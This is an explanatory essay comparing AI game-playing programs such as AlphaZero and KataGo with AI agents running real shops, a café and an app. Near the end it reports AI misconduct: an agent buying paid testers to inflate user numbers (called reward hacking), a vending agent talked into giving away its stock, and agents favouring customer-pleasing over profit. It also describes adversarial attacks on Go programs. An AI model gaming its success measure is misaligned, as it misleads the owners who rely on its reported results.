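# AI's success at games compared with its ability to act in the real world

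## What separates a game from the real world

Computer programs have played the board game Go better than any human for about ten years. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one, when experts thought such play was at least a decade away (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). In November 2026, an AI system running a small café in Stockholm was still losing money, with fewer than ten purchases on most days and AI running costs that matched or exceeded sales on many of them (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

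One café is weak evidence, since many new cafés lose money under human managers. The contrast with Go is still worth examining, because we can describe how playing Go and running a café differ as problems without judging the systems that attempt them.

### Agents and their actions

The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini, a language model. A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function that developers tune on examples) trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and use tools. On its own it only produces text. Andon Labs, the AI safety startup behind the café, gave Mona the means to order goods, hire staff and direct the baristas through the messaging service Slack, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop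 in which to act is called a scaffold.

A model with a scaffold makes an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and responds to their results. Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. AlphaGo is also an agent by that definition and most of the others.

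Agency is the degree to which a system chooses its own sub-goals, starts actions unprompted and adjusts them without human direction. Calling a system agentic does not imply that it is conscious. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people do when they discuss human agency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change, and how much its surroundings matter to people), goal complexity, and generality. They give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools, the same grade for autonomy, a 3. AlphaGo scores lower on efficacy (1 against 3), goal complexity (2 against 4) and generality (1 against 3). The grades are two people's judgements, so the exact figures should not be relied on, but they suggest that the difference between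 the systems does not lie in autonomy. AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but it can affect only a game of Go.

A consequential action changes something people care about outside a test, such as money, contracts, health or property, and may be hard to undo. In August 2026 Luna, an agent that runs a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) adds in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent had forgotten the policy it had written.

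In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, a number that stands for success. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. It is rather like a game, because somebody has picked the tasks and decided what counts as a good answer before the system starts.

### One description, filled in twice

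Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write a problem down as a Markov decision process. The same form covers many games under other names, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out: a game theorist's strategy, for instance, is a reinforcement learner's policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. The entries are these:

- the state, *s*: everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next
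- the action, *a*: one of the choices open in that state
- the transition, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*): the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state *s′*
- the reward, R(*s*, *a*): the number the agent receives for that step
- the end of the episode: the condition that stops the run

A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. The value of a state, V(*s*), is the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. Plaat gives the relation between one state's value and the next, which the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s:

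V(*s*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ · Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*)

Here *a* is the action the policy picks, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of the current state is the reward for the next step plus the average value of the possible next states, discounted by γ. A program that knows every term can, in principle, work backwards from the end to find the best action now.

For Go, every entry is available before anyone plays a stone. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero started with no human games to learn from, but with perfect knowledge of the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The state is the arrangement of stones, the colour to move and a short history of the board. The history is needed because Go's ko rule forbids certain repetitions, and Plaat notes that such rules, strictly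 speaking, break the requirement that the present position should be enough. There are 362 actions, one for each of the 361 points plus a pass, and the software excludes illegal moves. Each move leads to exactly one new position. The opponent's reply is uncertain, but the rules determine which replies are possible. The reward is zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and a fixed procedure counts the score.

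With γ set to 1 and every transition certain, Bellman's equation reduces to a simple rule: a position has the same value as the one that follows it, through to the final count, provided each side picks its best move. The rules of the game also serve as a simulator, a program that imitates an environment so that an agent can easily try actions many times. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours, or about 170 games a second.

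The same entries are much harder to fill in for a shop. Its state includes the stock and the cash, but also a supplier's reliability and what passers-by will want to eat tomorrow. The agent sees only part of this, through messages, invoices and sales records, so it has to base its actions on what it has seen and done so far. A Go player can forget earlier moves because the board shows the current position. Mona handled the shop's history badly. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account.

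The real world also has no list of legal actions. According to Landymore, Mona competently arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. Luna decides what to sell and at what price, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The agent has to think of such actions itself, and nothing alerts it to useful ones it missed. It isn't given the transition probabilities either. The effect of a price cut on sales depends on the street, the season and the competitor next door, and it may change from year to year.

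The reward is less well defined than the rest, because people can reasonably disagree about it. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, to be friendly and easygoing, and to work out the details itself. The instructions didn't say how much profit the café should give up for friendliness. Luna's reward is also open to disagreement, though its task seems simpler. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave the agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. But Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the shop as a controlled experiment in how AI performs with full responsibility for a business, and people running an experiment might find an instructive loss worth the money. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported both losses and contented employees. Someone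 who scores only the money would give the same month a different reward from someone who also scores the staff's welfare.

Unlike a game, a shop also has no set end. Until the lease expires or the money runs out, a bad month could be either a failure or an investment. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In Stockholm, Andon Labs hoped that the first weeks' losses reflected setup costs.

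The mathematics can still be applied to a shop. A modeller could assume ten products, a known demand for each and a horizon of one year, and solve the resulting problem exactly. But the solution would only be as good as the assumptions, and finding sound assumptions is a large part of a shopkeeper's job.

### Five differences

Go is a closed-ended problem because its rules, permitted moves and measure of success are fixed in advance. A shop operates in an open-ended environment, where all of these are partly unknown and can change. This distinction is too coarse to explain much, but it can be divided into five narrower ones, based on what is specified in Go but not fully specified for a shop.

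| Question | Entries concerned | Go | A shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the result? | Reward, end | The rules score every finished game | Profit shows late and has many causes; other aims have no agreed score |
| Is practice cheap and repeatable? | Transition | Millions of games, restarted at will | One shop, in real time, with real money |
| Has someone already defined the problem? | Action, reward | Completely | A loose aim; the agent must find the tasks and the options |
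| Is the situation familiar? | State, transition | The same board and rules in training and in play | New customers, suppliers and regulations |
| What does an error cost? | Reward, transition | One game | Money, a contract or somebody's job, sometimes for good |

The five differences are not independent. Errors with serious consequences make it harder to practise, and Plaat notes, when introducing reinforcement learning, that even taking an action in order to learn from it may be costly. But a task can differ from a game in some of these ways and not others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time, even when the theorem resembles nothing in the training data. A self-driving taxi also has a clear task, to bring the passenger safely to an address, but its actions on the road have persistent effects and are difficult or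 impossible to reverse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade Waymo's cars 4 for efficacy and AlphaGo 1. Any single-cause explanation of the gap between games and work has to account for how AI performs on tasks like these, which are hard in some respects and easy in others.

### The OECD's scales

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. This scale bears directly on two of the five questions. It covers nine domains, including language, problem solving and robotic intelligence. Each domain has five levels, and level 5 represents full human ability. The OECD places a system at a level only if it shows most of what the level describes "consistently and reliably".

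The problem-solving scale rates AI systems by how much of the problem they have to formulate themselves. At level 1, someone has already specified the problem precisely. At level 2, the problem comes in the conventional abstractions of a field such as engineering, and at level 3, in everyday language. A level 4 system watches a complex social environment, notices what needs solving and develops an approach. Level 5 adds unstructured problems that draw on several fields and interact with other problems. Skill at solving well-structured problems does little to raise a system's rating. The OECD placed planning programs at level 2 even though they had superhuman results in logistics.

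Other scales cover change in the environment. Level 4 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory requires a system to learn as it interacts with the world, in settings that are unknown, uncertain or changing. Household work is one example. The robotic scale runs from static settings that are fully known in advance to unstructured ones where the robot must also refine a vague instruction. As an environment, Go would rank near the bottom of both scales, and a café would rank much higher.

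The ratings are more out of date than the scales. They describe AI as of November 2024, when the experts put problem solving and robotic intelligence at level 2 and learning at level 3. *From PISA to AI*, the OECD's own summary, reports that language models alone got only level 1 for problem solving, below much older kinds of program. The OECD left the agents of 2025 for a later edition. Every domain came out at 2 or 3 partly because the experts had put steps that AI had already achieved at the bottom of the scales and the remaining ones at the top. Readers can therefore tell from a rating of 2 which kind of step comes next, but very little about how long it will take.

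The OECD's scales also don't measure whether anyone can check a result or whether a system can practice with little time or expense, because these are properties of a task and the OECD designed the scales to grade systems.

### Open games and closed jobs

Games and real-world work overlap in how clearly they define success. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* contrasts chess with "Red Dead Redemption", a video game set in the American West. The game's individual missions have clear endings, but the player lives as a morally troubled outlaw throughout, and it is hard to say what winning at that would mean. The article also reports that Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that language models almost always fail at games that are new to them. It mentions a partial counterexample, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which can play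 some three-dimensional games it was not trained on.

"Zork", a text adventure from 1977, has fixed rules, but players have to discover them by typing commands and reading what happens. In *Playing With AI* (2026), language models completed about 10% of the game on average, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. Laboratories have since replaced those models with stronger ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. They do show that fixed rules were not enough for the tested models to do well when they had to discover the rules themselves.

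But some paid work is as closed as chess. The OECD's examples for the lowest levels of its scales include reading postcodes and moving boxes of cereal in a warehouse from positions that engineers taught the robot beforehand. Often people have made such jobs closed. A factory standardises its parts and fixes their positions so that a robot arm that would be useless in a kitchen can work there all day. An owner who gives a shop's AI agent a fixed list of suppliers, a spending limit and a weekly stock count does something similar on a smaller scale, but also takes over part of the manager's job from the agent.

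## How programs came to beat people at games

Chess and Go both have fixed rules, but Go was harder for computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nineteen years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Programs like Deep Blue look ahead through an enormous number of positions and score each one with a formula. Grandmasters chose what the formula should count, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king, and programmers tuned how much each item mattered. In Go, Plaat writes, no scientist found scoring rules that worked, so programs had to learn how to judge positions.

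AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used only self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. In late 2017, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

### AlphaZero step by step

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead. The network takes in a position and, in a single pass, produces a probability for every move, written *p*, and the expected result for the player to move, written *v*. The value of *v* ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

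The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. For every move the program stores the network's probability, *P*, the number of times the search has visited the move, and *Q*, the average value of the positions it has found beyond it. It then repeats three steps, 800 times for each move it plays in training:

1. It walks down from the current position, at each node taking the move with the highest selection score, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
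2. It adds that position, and the network supplies *p* and *v* for it.
3. It carries *v* back up the path and updates the visits and *Q* of every move along the way. The value changes sides at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The selection score of a move is

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Here "total visits" counts visits to all the moves at the node, "visits" counts only those to the move being scored, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second adds a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

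Suppose a node has 16 visits divided among three candidate moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the rule in which *c* is about 1.25 for small trees and *Q* runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. With these values, the bonus for move A is 1.25 × 0.50 × 4 / 11, or 0.23.

| Move | *P* | Visits | *Q* | Bonus | Selection score |
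|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The search explores C next, although C has the lowest probability and the lowest average, because the bonus is larger for moves with few visits. C has had only one, which is little evidence of its value. If the new position beyond C has a value of 0.20, C's average drops to 0.30 and its score to 0.64, and the search goes back to A. If the new position is worth 0.90, C's score rises to 0.99 and the search looks further down that branch. When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move if it is in a match. In training, it adds variety by picking a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits.

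Every finished game becomes training material. For each position, the program keeps the share of visits that each move received, *π*, and the final result of the game, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) · log *p*(*a*) + λ‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network predicted *v* = 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. If the search ended with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% for the three moves above, the term would be 0.89 for the network's probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, compared with 0.80 for a perfect match. The last term, weighted by a small constant λ, discourages very large parameters, which are often a sign that the network has fitted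 chance features of particular games.

Because the search looks ahead, its visit shares are usually a better guide to good moves than the network's first estimate. Training moves the network's estimates towards these shares, so the next search starts from better estimates, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to label good moves, since the rules determine *z* and the search determines *π*.

For chess, the cycle ran through 44 million games in nine hours, generated on 5,000 of Google's own AI chips. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. At shogi, it lost eight of 100 games to the champion program Elmo. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero only against other programs, which were already stronger than human champions.

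### Unknown rules, hidden cards and human allies

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaced all three uses with a learned model. One part of its network turns recent observations into an internal state. A second part uses that state and a candidate action to predict the reward and the next internal state. A third produces *p* and *v*, as in AlphaZero. The internal state need not resemble a board, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, values and move choices correctly.

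MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. After 20 billion frames of play, it also set a record across 57 Atari video games, with a median score about twenty times that of human testers on the field's usual scale. Longer searches kept improving its play at Go, but in the Atari games the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its learned model was less accurate for those games.

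DeepMind no longer had to supply the rules, but MuZero still needed an environment in which it could practise without limit. It learned its model by playing the real games, and the game software returned the correct next screen and score every time.

Poker is a different problem because players cannot see each other's cards. A good move in Go is one that leads to a good position, but the value of a large bet in poker depends on what the opponent infers from it, which depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with a weak hand. A player who bets big only with strong cards gives them away, so good players also bluff, at random and at the right frequency. The program Libratus beat champions at two-player poker in 2017, partly by making unusually large bets that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), top players did not use at the time.

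Pluribus extended this to six players in 2019. It built a basic strategy through eight days of self-play on a single 64-core server, and refined it by searching ahead during play. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won by a statistically significant margin. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, point out that Pluribus depended on shortcuts specific to poker. (Sandholm was one of its two creators.)

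The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 combine hidden information with matches that last for thousands of decisions. In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It then won 99.4% of its games against the public. It played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters available. The result of a long match gives little information about which of thousands of actions mattered, so OpenAI added hand-designed rewards for progress during the match.

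DeepMind's AlphaStar, also from 2019, first learned to imitate human StarCraft players and then trained for 44 days in a league of agents. Some of these agents were there only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to cover them. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players, but this doesn't show that it could beat the world champion.

In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Self-play works less well in this game because copies of a program can settle on conventions that a human ally won't understand. Meta therefore trained Cicero's language model on messages from about 40,000 games between people, and kept its strategy close to the way people play. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked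 in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. These results don't show that it could beat the best human players.

### Recent wins at low cost

Programs took longer to play Stratego well than any of these games. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert human level, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best humans remained ahead.

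*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, and spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could rest and look for weaknesses.

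Ataraxos has one network for choosing moves and another for predicting the opponent's hidden pieces. The second was straightforward to train, because the simulator has the identity of every piece during self-play. During a match, the program uses it to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves under each arrangement, and shifts its choice towards the moves that do best.

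The main training run cost a few thousand dollars and used 16 graphics processors for a week. Sokota and colleagues estimate its computing cost at about 1/500 of DeepNash's, using a thirtieth as many games. That was still 163 million games, which would take a person more than 9,000 years of nonstop play at half an hour per game.

Zhang and Sandholm's recent program Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Running on consumer hardware, it beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, samples a few hundred of them, and computes a strategy that is close to optimal for the smaller game they make up. It did no self-play training and used Stockfish, an existing program for ordinary chess, to evaluate positions. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation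 with a simple formula, the new version scored 18% against the original.

The other program plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies search for each other's hidden base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent without human games or a league of opponents, and based its reward only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also led the public rankings in all ten weeks of a two-month trial. The leagues and hand-made rewards used for StarCraft and Dota 2 therefore may not be necessary in general, though Generals.io is much simpler than either game.

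### What the successes had in common

The methods varied, but the programs that learned by self-play all had an exact simulator, a clear score, the ability to restart at will and a vast amount of practice.

Straka and colleagues tested their simulator's accuracy by replaying 10,000 ranked games in it, and the simulated board matched the official one on every cell of every turn. The simulator can also run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. A fast simulator needs to be accurate because a program that practises in a slightly wrong world may learn to exploit the errors.

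A clear score isn't always enough to learn from. In Generals.io, an untrained agent moves at random and almost never finds the enemy base, so it rarely wins and has little to learn from. Straka and colleagues first placed the bases two to six cells apart, then widened the distance in stages as the agent improved. They could do this because they controlled the starting conditions. A researcher can also start a game from any position, make it easier, or replay one decision a thousand times with different choices, as Ataraxos does before every move.

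Cicero fits the list least well. A program can simulate Diplomacy's board exactly but not its human players, and Meta used records of human conversation to make up for that. Obscuro didn't rely on practice as the other programs did, but only because it borrowed Stockfish's evaluation.

Sokota and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own method. They expect it to work for many strategic problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. That excludes much of business and politics, where other people's reactions are the hardest part to simulate.

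### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. He lost the first and won the next two, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). The terms favored Shin, who started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

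Yet a few years earlier, a much weaker opponent had beaten KataGo almost every time without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side's moves, and could query the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies.

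The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary, using 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games with KataGo searching deeply enough to play well above any human. The second adversary was still weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it.

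The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounds the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped only somewhat. With ten million simulated positions per move, which can take over an hour on a home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

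People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone advantage. Shin, a far stronger player, needed a two-stone advantage to win by ordinary means.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the online discussion *there are probably no superhuman go ais*. The network probably learned to judge whether a group of stones is safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This shortcut works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on rings, which were too rare in training for the network to learn anything better. Wu was over 70% confident in the outline of this explanation.

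Researchers have since tried three defences, which Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

- **Practice on the weak spot.** From December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's training games began from positions with rings already on the board. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But a retrained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a new trick that did not involve rings.
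- **A repeated contest.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at a moderate search depth. At a greater depth it won only 4%, so the defence did raise the cost of an attack.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, a design that builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which fits Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack.

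The last result suggests that the type of network is not to blame, but rings may still have been too rare in training. Self-play would make them rare because both players share the same blind spot. Neither player sets the trap or loses by falling into it, so millions more games of the same kind add little. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but they cannot rule out a weakness of neural networks in general. Training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, might work better.

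KataGo's results against Shin and against the adversary differ because the opponents led it into different positions. A program's record against ordinary opponents is good evidence of how it will handle the positions they create, but weak evidence of how it will handle positions chosen to defeat it. Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness in Ataraxos is encouraging, but 20 games against one person is a far weaker test than an adversary trained for thousands of processor-days.

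Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, because Go offers an attacker only a narrow set of legal moves. A shop's customers and suppliers, for example, can try almost anything. But most of them have no reason to spend months looking for a way to make the shop fail, and an owner who notices a trick can change the rules the next day.

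## Agents running real businesses and releasing real products

A program can play the same opponent hundreds of times, but researchers testing how an agent copes with real customers and real money usually get a single attempt, because they can't open the same shop repeatedly. They therefore study that attempt closely.

### Open-world evaluation

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this kind of test an open-world evaluation. It gives an agent one or a few long, real tasks, and the researchers judge the agent mainly by reading what it did. Kapoor and colleagues look for five features:

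- The agent deals with live services or customers, not a sealed-off copy of them.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are few enough tasks to examine each one closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- The researchers rely on the agent's logs more than on a single score.

A test doesn't need to have all five. In "Claude Plays Pokémon", a language model plays a video game in a sealed-off environment. Kapoor and colleagues still count it because it is one long task with some human help, and people judge it by how the model plays.

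They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate an AI's abilities. Any task precise enough for automatic scoring is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a high score may reflect practice on similar tasks. A low score may have a trivial cause, such as a website that asks visitors to prove they are human. Benchmarks also contain too many tasks for anyone to spend much on each. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent about $20,000 on one test in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents' compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. A benchmark with several hundred tasks of that size would cost millions of dollars.

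Open-world evaluations have their own weaknesses, which Kapoor and colleagues list. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do, so a handful of runs isn't enough to rank models. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, since the internet and the customers change. One success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen. Human help makes it hard to tell how much credit the agent deserves. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so even careful readers will miss things. Often the only account of a test comes from the people who ran it.

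### An office shop at Anthropic

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation released in February 2025 in which a model runs a vending machine. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, describes the best-known run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its failing business, but the simulation had no way to close it and kept charging $2 a day for the site. The model reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, and its messages became more frantic when nobody answered.

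The founders then wanted to try the same thing with real goods. They expected vandals to wreck a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, already a customer, for space in its San Francisco office. This became Project Vend. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius, searching the web for products, setting prices, tracking stock and emailing wholesalers. When the fridge needed filling, Claudius emailed Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work.

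The shop lost money at first, which IntuitionLabs attributes to a discount scheme and other errors. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same weakness across the company's agents, which used their tools well and handled small tasks but planned poorly over longer periods and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff intervened regularly, and the results would probably have been worse without that help.

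Language models are trained to be helpful, but a shopkeeper who can't refuse a discount will soon go out of business. As one remedy, Andon Labs gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. This created new problems. Latent Space recounts that a person briefly became Claudius's chief executive through a rigged election, and that groups of agents can drift back into behaving like helpful assistants.

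Customers who set out to exploit an agent can do much more damage. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters talked another of these vending machines into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were looking for a weakness, like the adversary that beat KataGo, but they found one through conversation alone.

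### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the fridge had led to full-sized shops and cafés within a year. The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. By mid-September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to a visiting SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model. It lost about $8,000 a month, and at that rate the money would run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. The underlying rate may be lower, since a new shop spends heavily on fittings and first stock.

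The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, although the street gets plenty of foot traffic. The shop sold board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks. To buy a can of Olipop soda, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. The human clerk at the counter was not allowed to take the order.

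That clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers. It also checks photographs of the shop floor, and has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Carson to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it is flexible when staff need time off.

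Luna also relied on people for the dismissal that made headlines in August. It issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Somebody first had to remind Luna of its own lateness policy, according to Stan.

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. If Barmann is right, that would help explain why nobody has replaced the manager or the stock.

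PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published in May, reported strong business at the Stockholm café two weeks after the handover. Tuutti reported that by November the café had few customers and was losing money. Curiosity about the AI manager and press coverage of it probably drew many of the first customers, so the early sales were a poor guide to the café's prospects. The later losses are better evidence, though they come from only one café.

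Andon Labs has since tried to address the small number of experiments. In September 2026 it announced Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses. Pion gives an agent email, a telephone, a bank account, a browser and a secure place to run programs, and Andon Labs says the platform can run any company autonomously. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs hopes outsiders will use it to run far more experiments, in more fields, than the company could alone. Because Andon Labs now also has a product to promote, independent accounts of those experiments would be useful.

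### Bottleneck Labs' two trials

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, gave agents more freedom, and they behaved worse. The company ran the tests and wrote both reports itself, though it has published the full logs of the second test.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first trial, in July 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. The agent had $350, an email account and full control of a Mac, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. It finished with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50. Bottleneck Labs' headline loss was $447, far more than the $99.50 that left the accounts. The rest may be the cost of running the model, which the company counted as a loss in its second trial.

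The agent spent the $99.50 on 50 paid testers from a user-testing service to raise the user count, and it set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app. In effect, it was paying people to become customers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In the last 12 hours, the agent also changed the app's price six times and ended by making it free.

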